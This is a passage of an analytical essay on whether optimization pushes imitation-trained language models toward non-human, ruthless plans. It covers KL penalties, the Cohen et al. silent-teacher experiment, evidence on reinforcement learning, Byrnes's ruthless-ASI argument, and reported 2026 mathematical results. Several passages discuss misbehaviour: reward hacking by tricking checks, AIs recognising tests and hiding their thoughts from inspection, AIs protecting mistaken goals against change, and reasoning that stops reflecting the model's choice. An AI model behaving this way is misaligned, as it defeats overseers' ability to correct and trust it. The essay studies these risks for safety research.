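where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best possible result is a reweighted version of the original model:

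$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The penalty makes the ideal result depend partly on the original probabilities. Without it, the ideal result puts all its probability on the top-scoring output, even if many others are nearly as good. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps.

If the reward in the shop example is forecast profit, relabelling expired meat has a reward of £900, against £200 and £150 for the two honest plans. The original model gives relabelling a probability of 0.1%. Selection raises this to 3.5% with $\beta$ at £200, 57% at £100, and above 99.9% at £50. A high enough forecast will make any plan likely if the original model gives it some probability, even if people would rarely choose it.

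A limit on KL divergence is also weaker than a quantilizer's limit because it applies to an average over actions. The quantilizer with $q=0.001$ moves 6.9 nats from the base distribution and causes the one-in-a-million disaster at most 0.1% of the time. An agent allowed the same 6.9 nats could follow the base distribution 45% of the time and cause the disaster the other 55%.

### When the standard is itself an imitation

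All of this assumes that the base distribution describes people correctly. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that the penalty fails because this assumption doesn't hold. Training keeps the imitator from giving very low probability to things people do, but it can't ensure that the imitator rules out everything people would never do. Suppose no person would ever cause the disaster, and the one-in-a-million figure reflects only the imitator's uncertainty. Then the agent that causes it 55% of the time has a divergence of only 6.9 nats from the imitator but an infinite divergence from real people.

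Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible explanation of its data and gives simpler ones more weight. One explanation is that people will keep acting as they have. Another is that they will do so only until something unprecedented happens, and then do whatever brings the most reward. The second takes longer to state, so it gets less weight, but the imitator can't rule it out because both fit the data equally well.

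An agent can exploit this by waiting for the event and then acting on the second explanation. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second explanation has about a millionth of the weight of the first, and the penalty for switching is at most about 14 nats. A real description would need far more than 20 bits, since it has to specify the event, the reward and a method of search. But the penalty applies only once, so even 1,000 bits would add only about 0.0007 nats per token over a million tokens. More training data does little to prevent this, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

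The imitator by itself would almost never act on the second explanation, so the theorem is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's argument that pure imitation is probably safe. The problem arises when an optimizer searches for anything the imitator has not ruled out.

The experiment tested part of this argument. The base model Mixtral-8x7B played a student, and an agent built on the same model learned to play a teacher. The agent's reward was another program's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens.

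With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5, so a long exchange of silences produced a high total reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing used almost no more of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same behaviour with moderate success. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

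Ten nats corresponds to a rarity of roughly one in 22,000, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. They infer that the agent's behaviour moved further from people's than from the model's. This is plausible, but Mixtral learned from more than conversations, and blank forms and broken transcripts may make empty turns less rare in its data than among teachers. Silence is also a very simple behaviour, so although the experiment shows that an agent can lock a model into a simple pattern using few nats, it doesn't show that a complicated plan to seize resources would need as few.

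When the researchers made conversations longer without raising the 20-nat budget, the divergence per token fell, but a larger share of the teacher's replies was empty. This suggests that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If one of the models is correct, staying close to this imitator guarantees staying at least as close to the person. The lowered probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to build a good practical version.

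Ordinary KL penalties can still significantly reduce the exploitation of errors in the reward, though they also restrict what the model can learn, according to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025). *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that a strong penalty holds performance down unless the original model was already good, while a weak one lets the model exploit the errors. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that some developers have stopped using the penalty, including the teams behind the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo. For models trained without it, the reweighting formula no longer describes the goal of training, and how close they stay to human text depends on what the training happens to leave unchanged.

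### Search that stays close to people

In games, a moderate amount of search can make an imitator both stronger and more human-like. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added AlphaGo's kind of tree search to networks trained on human games. For a fixed number of simulations, raising the constant in its formula, and so the bonus for human-like moves, has much the same effect as strengthening a KL penalty. With 50 simulations per move, the programs predicted this share of human moves:

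| Constant | Chess players rated 1900–1999 | Go professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Network without search | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 57.1% |

With some search settings, the Maia chess network won more than 90% of games against the same network without search, and still predicted people's moves better. Maia's developers had found that search with a standard engine's settings made its predictions worse. The improvement in prediction was larger for stronger players, as one would expect if they calculate more. People search too, so an imitator that doesn't search leaves out part of how they choose moves. Lowering the constant gave the search scores more weight, and below about 2 this made the moves less human again.

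The researchers also tested a version of Diplomacy without messages, in which seven players must both cooperate and compete. Their program considered up to 30 likely human actions for each player and estimated the results with a network trained on human games. With a fairly strong penalty for departing from human play, it predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as high. With a much weaker penalty, it scored higher and predicted human moves better than search without a penalty. Two agents trained by reinforcement learning alone predicted only 29% and 38% of human moves.

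Later work has refined this approach. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes a program that searches longer in positions where it predicts a person would think longer. In 7,483 games against 2,412 people, it came within 49 rating points of its opponents' strength on average. In 2026 Carlson applied engine corrections to a network trained on human games, in Go as well as chess.

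These results are evidence against the idea that any search makes plans alien. They are weaker evidence about extreme strategies, because a program can predict 54% of human moves and still be badly wrong about one-in-a-million moves. In Diplomacy, the settings that scored highest were not the ones that best predicted human moves, so a developer who cared only about winning would have chosen a weaker penalty.

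## What reinforcement learning on outcomes adds to human data

The search programs for chess and Diplomacy compared moves each time they played and left their networks unchanged. Outcome-based reinforcement learning changes the network itself, so the model can later give a high-scoring answer without a search. Premise 1 is that the competence of language models comes mainly from human data. That premise would be in doubt if models learned important skills from this training that they had not learned from human data.

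### One training step

Suppose the task is a maths problem with a known answer. The model writes eight solutions, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A popular method called GRPO then scores each solution against the others for the same problem:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of the eight pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing solution scores +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. Training makes every token in the passing solutions more likely and every token in the failing ones less likely, in proportion to these scores. It repeats this over many problems, for hundreds or thousands of steps.

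The program checks only the answer, so a passing solution may contain a pointless detour, which training also strengthens. This effect tends to cancel out over many solutions. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows that GRPO strengthens whatever is more common in the successes than in the failures on the same problem, and weakens whatever is more common in the failures.

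Unless developers add a KL penalty, nothing in this procedure requires a solution to look human. Human data still matters because the model writes the solutions itself, at first from the distribution it learned from that data. If all eight solutions to a problem fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A solution that the model writes once in 10 attempts has a 57% chance of appearing among the eight, compared with 0.08% for one that it writes once in 10,000 attempts.

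### What the base model could already do

If training only makes a model's better answers more frequent, the base model should solve the same problems when it gets enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by counting a problem as solved if at least one of many attempts was right. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 maths problems and tested it on 821 others:

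| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success on a single attempt but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. The same pattern appeared in code and in problems with pictures, and in models with up to 32 billion parameters. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a contest when it had many attempts. A trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

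Some of the base model's successes could be lucky guesses, since faulty reasoning can still produce the right number. So the researchers read its solutions to 25 school maths problems that it rarely got right, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. Luck is even less likely to explain the results on code, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, obtained similar gains without further training. They repeatedly cut a solution at a random point, had the base model rewrite the rest, and tended to keep whichever full version had the higher probability under the model. They set the strength of this preference so that a solution twice as probable as another would come up 16 times as often.

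Lowering the temperature has a different effect, because it sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose 40% of a model's solutions begin with step A and all continue in the same way, while the other 60% begin with step B and split evenly between two continuations. At a temperature of 0.25, the model would begin with A about 16% of the time. With Karan and Du's method, it would begin with A 61% of the time, because A leads to the most probable complete solution.

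On 500 maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 49.6% right with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with the new method and 78.5% after GRPO. On a programming test the figures were 32.9%, 57.3% and 53.7%, although the GRPO training used only maths. The new method needs nearly nine times as many tokens, but it uses no information about which answers are right, so its gains must come from ability the base model already had. The comparison is less fair for a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, because its GRPO training probably went badly. It barely improved the model's maths and made its programming worse.

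Neither experiment shows what changes inside the network. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared nine base models with versions trained to reason at length. They grouped the sentences in the trained models' reasoning by function, such as checking a result or going back to an earlier step. For each function, they found a direction of internal activity that made the base model perform it. They then let the base model write, and used the trained model only to decide when to apply one of these directions.

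For the four models trained only by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the improvement on average, although the researchers steered only 5–12% of the tokens. For four models trained to copy a stronger model's solutions, the average was 11%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use methods it already has. The 76% may slightly overstate what the base model could already do, because the trained model also identified every token where the two disagreed, and knowing where to intervene is a good part of solving a problem.

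Other evidence from post-training supports the same conclusion. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from training all of them. So few parameters could hardly store a new skill, so the training may be activating one the model already has. Guo et al., in *All Code, No Thought*, found that models reason better in ciphers common in pretraining data than in obscure ones, and that further fine-tuning improves ciphered reasoning only slowly.

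### How a rare answer becomes the usual one

These results support premise 1, at least for the models tested, but they give much less support to premise 3, that the resulting plans are human-typical. Training can turn a solution that a base model finds once in 256 attempts into the normal response. Such a solution is within the base model's abilities, but neither the model nor the people it imitates would usually produce it.

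Suppose a base model uses an ordinary method on 99.9% of attempts at some task and an odd method on 0.1%. The ordinary method passes the check 1% of the time, purely by luck, and the odd one always passes. Developers collect the passing attempts, train the model to imitate them, and repeat:

| Round | Share of attempts using the odd method |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% |
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 90.9% |
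| 3 | 99.9% |

The model has learned nothing new in these three rounds, because the base model could already produce every answer it gives. The rounds have made the odd method routine, which is what the developers wanted if the method is a clever proof, but means they have trained the model to cheat if the method is a way to trick the check.

If both methods had passed equally often, the unusual one would have stayed at 0.1%. Selecting by results therefore preserves human habits as long as they pass the check as often as the alternatives. It replaces them where they fail, which is also where developers have the most to gain from training.

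### Skills the base model did not have

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper limit on what current reinforcement learning can achieve. Several later experiments contradict this as a general rule.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model invented operations on strings of letters. One operation might reverse a string and another might double every letter, so that applying both to "cat" gives "ttaacc". The model first learned each operation separately by next-token training. Reinforcement learning on combinations then taught it to handle combinations it had never seen, including ones with more than two operations. The skill carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these gains.

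Yuan and colleagues suggest that comparisons like Yue's are misleading because they use tasks where the base model already does well with many attempts, which leaves little room for training to add anything. This criticism is fair, since Qwen2.5-7B could already solve 69% of the test problems when given 256 attempts at each.

However, when Yuan's team used reinforcement learning only on single operations, the model did not learn to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly found that, in maths, models often scored above 69% on each of two skills but struggled with problems that required both. Their accuracy also stayed near zero in most tests that called for a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practising skills separately may not be enough for tasks that combine them, while training on the combined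 tasks also improves the individual skills.

*Select and Improve (2026)* trained models with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems, where each answer feeds into the next. The training helped a lot if the model had already seen worked examples of two-problem chains, but not at all if it had only learned to solve the problems individually. The paper describes this result as in tension with Yuan's. One possible explanation is that the model never completed a chain without the examples, so every attempt scored zero and training had no successful attempts to reinforce.

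The clearest case of a new strategy comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues, who built a small artificial world to know exactly what the base model had seen. In this world, certain strings shrink to single letters, so "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". The model learned these single steps in pretraining. It then had to reduce a long string to one particular letter, and received a reward only for ending on that letter. On the harder problems, working step by step took more than the 256 tokens it was allowed.

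The model could solve these problems only with shortcuts it had not practised, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Most of the shortcuts in its solutions were valid, and by the end of training it was mostly reusing shortcuts it had found earlier.

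These shortcuts appeared late, beginning to spread around training step 5,000 and overtaking the ordinary steps around step 12,500. Training steps aren't directly comparable across experiments, but a run of 450 could easily end before anything similar happened. Abdulsalam and colleagues also cite *ProRL* (2025), which argues that prolonged reinforcement learning lets language models solve some problems that their base models couldn't, even with extensive sampling. Their own test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, supports this. After training to simplify logic circuits, the model found valid short solutions in 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before.

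Training could produce solutions that the base model would almost never reach, just by making it more reliable at steps it already sometimes gets right. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will produce the whole solution once in ten billion attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will produce the whole solution 35% of the time.

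Marks and colleagues mention more evidence against the view that post-training only draws out existing ability. Donoway and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small pretrained models on difficult chess puzzles, and the models seemed to learn the skill from scratch. But fine-tuning can show a model the right answers, so this is better evidence that post-training can teach new skills than that rewards alone can.

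### Expert iteration

The strongest case of skill without human data is AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, which began with random parameters and played only against itself. It learned by *expert iteration*, a cycle in which search and training improve each other:

1. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning.
2. A tree search uses these suggestions and estimates to find better moves than the network would have chosen alone.
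3. Training adjusts the network to suggest the moves the search preferred and to predict who actually won.
4. The improved network guides the next search.

In the earlier AlphaGo example, the search ran more than 100,000 simulations before half of them had gone to a strange move that the network had given a probability of 1 in 10,000. If training then taught the network to match each move's share of the simulations, it would give the strange move a probability of about 50%, and the next search would try it within two simulations.

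Repeating this many times produces a network that plays well without searching ahead, using heuristics that no person supplied. The chess network Leela learned from search results in this way. Its heuristics fit premise 2 but not premise 1. People may also learn from such heuristics. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap (2023)*, chess grandmasters studied AlphaZero's calculations on puzzles that illustrated its concepts, then tried to apply the same concepts to new puzzles.

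Training a language model on its own successful answers is a simple form of expert iteration. Sampling many answers and checking them replaces the tree search, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that passed. This form is weaker because the model can find only answers it already sometimes writes. Yue and colleagues point out that there are vastly more possible texts than possible moves in Go. A language model with random parameters would write gibberish and almost never earn a reward. Pretraining makes success possible, but it also keeps exploration close to what the model already tends to write, since most text that differs from this is nonsense and fails the check.

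Recent chess experiments show how much depends on this starting point. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters that learned from human games, then from artificial examples of reasoning, and finally by reinforcement learning on puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the researchers could predict a model's final skill well from how accurately it had predicted human games. Models that had seen more human games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues used another chess network to grade a language model's moves, but the model's improvement was limited. They suspect that the model had learned too little about chess in pretraining.

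Human data can therefore be essential for learning a skill without limiting how good the model can become at it. A child who learns arithmetic from a teacher may later prove a theorem that the teacher could not.

### Which tasks, and how much training

For maths and programming problems that a base model can solve in a few hundred attempts, the evidence suggests that most of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from using existing abilities more reliably. To learn new strategies, a model seems to need a dependable automatic check, the component skills already in place, and practice on problems that combine them, often for a long time. Sun, Cao and colleagues similarly conclude that reinforcement learning can discover something new if developers train the model in the right way. For tasks that nobody can check automatically, such as giving good advice to a grieving friend, this kind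 of training has no reliable measure of success to learn from, and human examples and judgments probably matter much more.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning merely elicits existing abilities in the most capable models, because nearly all these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and much less training than a leading developer can afford. Marks and colleagues don't say how much of the growth in post-training during 2025 was reinforcement learning, or how post-training compared with pretraining. They expect the case for mere elicitation to weaken as post-training grows. Developers can most easily add training on tasks that can be checked automatically, so premise 1 is probably least secure in programming and mathematics, where models have advanced furthest.

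We also don't know whether models will keep reasoning in text that people can follow. Modest training seems to change the text little. Yue and colleagues found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to a trained model's solutions, although they checked only two problems. In Karan and Du's experiment, GRPO lengthened the average solution only from 600 tokens to 671. But the shortcuts in Abdulsalam's artificial world skipped steps that the model had once written out, and a reader without the list of rules would have had trouble checking those shortcuts.

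A model's written reasoning can also stay readable after it stops explaining the model's choice. In *Reasoning Through Chess*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) got the strongest play from a language model by training it to name the best move and then applying reinforcement learning. After this training, the model's reasoning no longer matched the move it chose. The reward depended on the move, so a mismatch did not lower the reward.

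According to the persona selection model, reasoning should remain readable if the network treats it as the Assistant's thinking. Marks and colleagues aren't sure that it does. The network might instead treat the text as working space for producing an answer, and then nothing in particular about training would keep it in a language people understand.

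## The argument that going beyond human knowledge requires outcome-driven search

Most of the experiments on reinforcement learning used problems that people could already solve. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, would have to solve many that nobody can. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that imitation can't produce such a system. His argument runs roughly as follows:

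1. An AI that builds innovative companies for years or invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation of skilled people. The other is *consequentialism*, which here means wanting certain results and searching for actions that bring them about.
3. Imitation can't take a system far beyond the data people have produced.
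4. A superintelligence must therefore get its power from consequentialism.
5. Consequentialism is ruthless by default. Unless designers find a way to prevent it, the AI will lie, cheat and let people die whenever that serves its aims.

Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI rather than from language models. If someone makes language models superintelligent, he thinks the changes required will make them ruthless too. He can therefore agree with Cohen and Hutter that imitators are fairly safe and still expect disaster.

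The fifth step draws on decades of experience with reinforcement learning and planning programs, which tend to exploit any gap in their objective. Byrnes says such algorithms turn harmless-sounding aims into frightening ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes "make it as likely as possible that the human is happy", which the algorithm might do by forcibly drugging the human. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

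### Plans that would work

Older versions of the argument located the danger in the plan rather than in the AI that produced it. In a 2021 debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that an AI that only suggested plans would be hardly any safer than one that acted, because a plan powerful enough to achieve a very hard goal is dangerous whoever carries it out.

Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, gave a stark version of this argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He considers a plan picked at random from all possible plans that would achieve some superhuman feat of technology, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer. He thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, even though nobody malicious wrote it, because most plans that succeed at something so hard involve gathering resources and removing obstacles, and people use resources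 and create obstacles.

A language model instead draws plans from a base distribution in which murderous plans are very rare. But selecting for success can cancel that advantage. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's suggestions is ruthless, and ruthless plans achieve the goal 10% of the time. If ordinary plans succeed 1% of the time, about 1% of the successful plans are ruthless, but that share rises to about 99% if ordinary plans succeed once in a million attempts.

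So Bensinger's conclusion can hold even for a human-like planner if ordinary methods almost never work and ruthless ones work much better. Whether both conditions hold for a given goal is an empirical question. Ruthlessness presumably helps a lot with seizing a country and very little with finding a better battery. An AI that becomes more skilled also gets better at the ordinary methods.

Soares argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023) that a system needs something like wants to finish long projects. Such projects run into unforeseen obstacles, so the system has to keep finding new ways toward the result. Soares calls this behaviour wanting, without implying anything about feelings. That seems right, but we can't infer from persistence alone which methods a system will consider. A builder also keeps finding ways around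 bad weather and late deliveries, but doesn't steal when the money runs short.

### The sealed box

To support his claim about human data, Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in the comments under his essay. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and running them for the equivalent of thousands of years. He asks whether they would make progress comparable to humanity's since 30,000 BC. People invented writing, science and industry in that time with essentially the same brains and without anyone supplying training data. Byrnes thinks language models as we know them couldn't do it.

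Language models would need somewhere to store what they discovered. Byrnes expects them to fail if they rely on notes, because they cope badly with many interlocking ideas unlike anything in their training. He imagines trying to invent linear algebra with a series of competent adults who have never heard of it. Each works for an hour, leaves notes for the others and is fired. Nobody would have time to become familiar with matrices and eigenvectors, let alone develop the subject further.

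The models would therefore have to keep adjusting their own connections, and some process would have to select which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, Byrnes expects that errors would compound until the process produced nonsense. He concludes that the selection must depend on results. Over centuries, what the models had learned from people would make up a shrinking share of their knowledge.

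One commenter replied that people do invent new fields, so a model that can't is a bad imitation of a person. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate someone as they are today, and as they would be after a month of studying category theory, without being able to imitate how that person changes during the month. He thinks a model that read the diaries of 1,000 students of category theory would learn the subject and the usual misconceptions about it, but he doubts that it would learn how to make sense of a subject that doesn't exist yet.

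Byrnes may be right about current training, but the claim is a prediction about how models generalize, and experiments could refute it. Selecting ideas by their results also doesn't necessarily make a system ruthless. A mathematician keeps a lemma because the proof holds, and an engineer keeps a design because the bridge stands. Such tests remove false ideas without rewarding harm. Selecting by results becomes dangerous when the ideas are strategies for gaining money or influence, since deceiving people can make those strategies work better.

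Other commenters questioned whether imitation and consequentialism are the only options. One pointed out that people learn a lot simply from being surprised, which is neither imitation nor an especially risky pursuit of results. Another suggested having a model think for a long time, write up its best conclusions and train on them. Byrnes replies that this would also train the model on its mistakes and make it more confident in them. That objection is weaker when something, such as a proof checker, can catch the mistakes.

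### Approval as a reward

The most obvious objection to the fifth step is that people plan for results, and most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and tried to explain why they aren't in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (December 2025). He thinks the human brain has an innate *Approval Reward*. Suppose a person and Zoe are paying attention to each other. The person feels good if Zoe seems pleased and bad if she seems unhappy. The reward also extends to when Zoe is absent and the person only imagines her reaction. Byrnes suspects that it affects most people thousands of times a day.

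He thinks this reward also explains why people rarely start a long plan unless its first step brings approval. An 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor has never been rewarded for being a doctor, but can feel proud immediately.

Developers can't reproduce this just by rewarding good behaviour. If someone secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be seen following them, so it could still break them in private. The human reward differs because it responds to a person's own thoughts, so someone can feel ashamed just for considering cheating a friend.

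Byrnes thinks Approval Reward also affects which desires people want to keep. An agent that wants to cure cancer and has no Approval Reward has a reason to keep wanting it, since losing the desire would make a cure less likely. But people often want to have the desires their friends and heroes would admire, so they can welcome a change in their own values. An AI without this reward would tend to protect its original goals, including any that its developers gave it by mistake.

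Byrnes argues that a reinforcement learning agent would have no Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately wrote one, which nobody knows how to do. An ideal utility maximizer, which ranks outcomes by a fixed score, can't have one that produces the effects it has in humans. Language models already show some of the behaviour Approval Reward causes, because they imitate people who have it. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether this behaviour would survive in much more capable models, and in the December essay Byrnes says he doesn't know who is right. Two months later, he was confident that superhuman language models would be ruthless. That confidence therefore depends heavily on his claim that further learning would dilute what they got from people.

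The theory is speculative as neuroscience, and Byrnes accepts that the details aren't settled. But even if it is right about people, it doesn't show that only the human kind of reward can produce restraint. One commenter argued that evolution pressured people to seem like trustworthy allies, and that most became fairly trustworthy because pretending is hard to keep up. AI developers could apply similar pressure, with other capable AIs as judges.

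Byrnes answers that a ruthless agent can copy anything a kind agent does whenever that helps it, so selecting agents by results would at best favour neither, and would favour the ruthless one whenever it could cheat undetected. He thinks people are a poor counterexample because evolution couldn't easily build in a direct desire for grandchildren, and because people aren't clever enough to pursue such a desire consistently over a lifetime. The commenter expects the judges to improve along with the agents they judge, and points out that developers can look inside an AI and run it repeatedly in the same situation. Byrnes replies that a clever AI would recognise tests, and that training it until its internals look innocent would teach it to hide its thoughts.

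### Whether good character would be diluted

Another commenter was moderately optimistic that an AI based on language models could pursue results much as a very good human scientist or entrepreneur does and still keep a decent character. The commenter reasoned that developers could keep training its character after it starts to learn for itself, and that it could check new lessons against its existing values, much as people interpret their experiences in light of what they already care about. The commenter was more nervous about superintelligence, but thought the argument might hold even there.

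A simple calculation shows how this would change Byrnes's picture. Suppose a model's original training counts as one unit, and the model learns one more unit every century. After 99 centuries, the original training is 1% of the total, and its share keeps shrinking toward zero. If a tenth of each new unit is training in good character, that training stays at about 10% of the total however long the process runs.

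Ten percent of the training might be plenty or far too little, depending on the other 90%. If the rest is mathematics, it may hardly affect how the model treats people. If the rest rewards profit, and fraud raises profit, the two parts will conflict. The amount of each matters less than how often they conflict and which has the stronger effect when they do.

Byrnes thinks people who focus on language models tend to assume that continual learning will be solved somehow, without asking what will determine which lessons are kept. This is a fair challenge. Checking new lessons against a model's existing values helps only if those values stay sound, and a model that gradually came to excuse small frauds would not detect the change this way.

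### Searches that stay within their subject

Byrnes does not object to ruthless consequentialism in chess or chip design. A chess engine will sacrifice any piece to win, but its search covers only chess moves. If developers could get what they wanted from many such limited systems, his fifth step would matter much less.

He doesn't think they would stop there, because AI that can act in the world and work things out for itself would be worth vastly more. Jeff Bezos made about $250 billion, so 100 AIs of similar ability might in principle make $25 trillion. An AI that starts a company has to deal with customers, rivals and regulators, any of whom can become an obstacle to remove. This argument is about what people will choose to build, and it doesn't show that every superhuman achievement needs a search of that kind.

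Mathematics is a good place to look for achievements that don't require extreme strategies. Deceiving people doesn't make a proof valid, and a computer can check the proof.

### How Claude found a faster algorithm

In the autumn of 2026, AI produced two mathematical results that bear on whether language models can go far beyond human data. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of determining whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero. The usual method takes about $n^2$ steps. For decades nobody found a method with a smaller exponent, and many researchers assumed none existed. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of $n$ points, which takes about $n^3$ steps by the usual method.

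*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions with an algorithm that Claude had discovered. The exponent falls to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a billion numbers, the change in exponent alone saves less than 2% of the steps, and the method's fixed overhead is enormous, so its importance is theoretical.

An Anthropic employee was using an internal research model to study open problems in cryptography. One task was to verify and improve some constructions that are secure only if a related problem is hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. It wrote 16 million tokens in the process, with no human input.

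The algorithm multiplies two large tables of numbers when only a small selection of the answers matters. Don Coppersmith's 1982 method, which uses an identity Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, breaks such a multiplication into a branching tree of smaller ones. Claude's version follows only the branches needed for the wanted answers. Each answer needs one final multiplication of its own, but the answers share all their other multiplications, so a small selection needs far fewer in total. Researchers had already shown how to convert 3SUM and the route problem into problems of this kind, mainly to argue that those problems were hard.

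Almost every ingredient therefore came from people. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried and failed to cut unneeded operations from a related method. Six weeks after their paper, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different fast algorithm for 3SUM and extended the approach to further problems. The discovery was well beyond what anyone had done, but people could understand it and build on it quickly.

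### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread, had been open since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected a solution in the 2040s, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

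Human guidance mattered more here than for 3SUM. In a letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he had Claude and himself combine two ideas, one of them new, from a simplified version of the problem, and steered the work to the right setting for the real one. Claude then went far ahead of him. The proof is based on an argument by Sergei Stepanov that settled a simpler relative of the hypothesis. A central part of that argument has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, so Claude proposed to imitate it with a long chain of theta lifts, an established operation in number theory. To study the primes up to a million, the chain would have about 1,000 links. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

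Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises press reports that contrast Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. In one report, a number theorist says the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the proof independently and has begun a human-readable guide to it, including a census of the published results the proof uses.

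The proof is some evidence against Byrnes's view of notes. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, too much for a model to consider at once, and much of it can't have been in the original training data. A Lean library reduces this difficulty because a later step can use a proved statement without rereading its proof. Still, the ideas were mostly developments of known number theory, while Byrnes's box requires whole new fields, each built on the last, without someone like Alpöge to choose the direction.

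### Imitation, search or both

Neither result came from imitation alone, since nobody had written down these answers. Sixteen million tokens is roughly the length of a hundred novels, which leaves a lot of room to try ideas and abandon them. Some of Anthropic's research agents divide up this work. Anthropic published an annotated record of one, in which a main session directs other copies of Claude, some acting as referees. The record omits the model's private reasoning, so readers can see the proposals and the checks but not everything that led to them.

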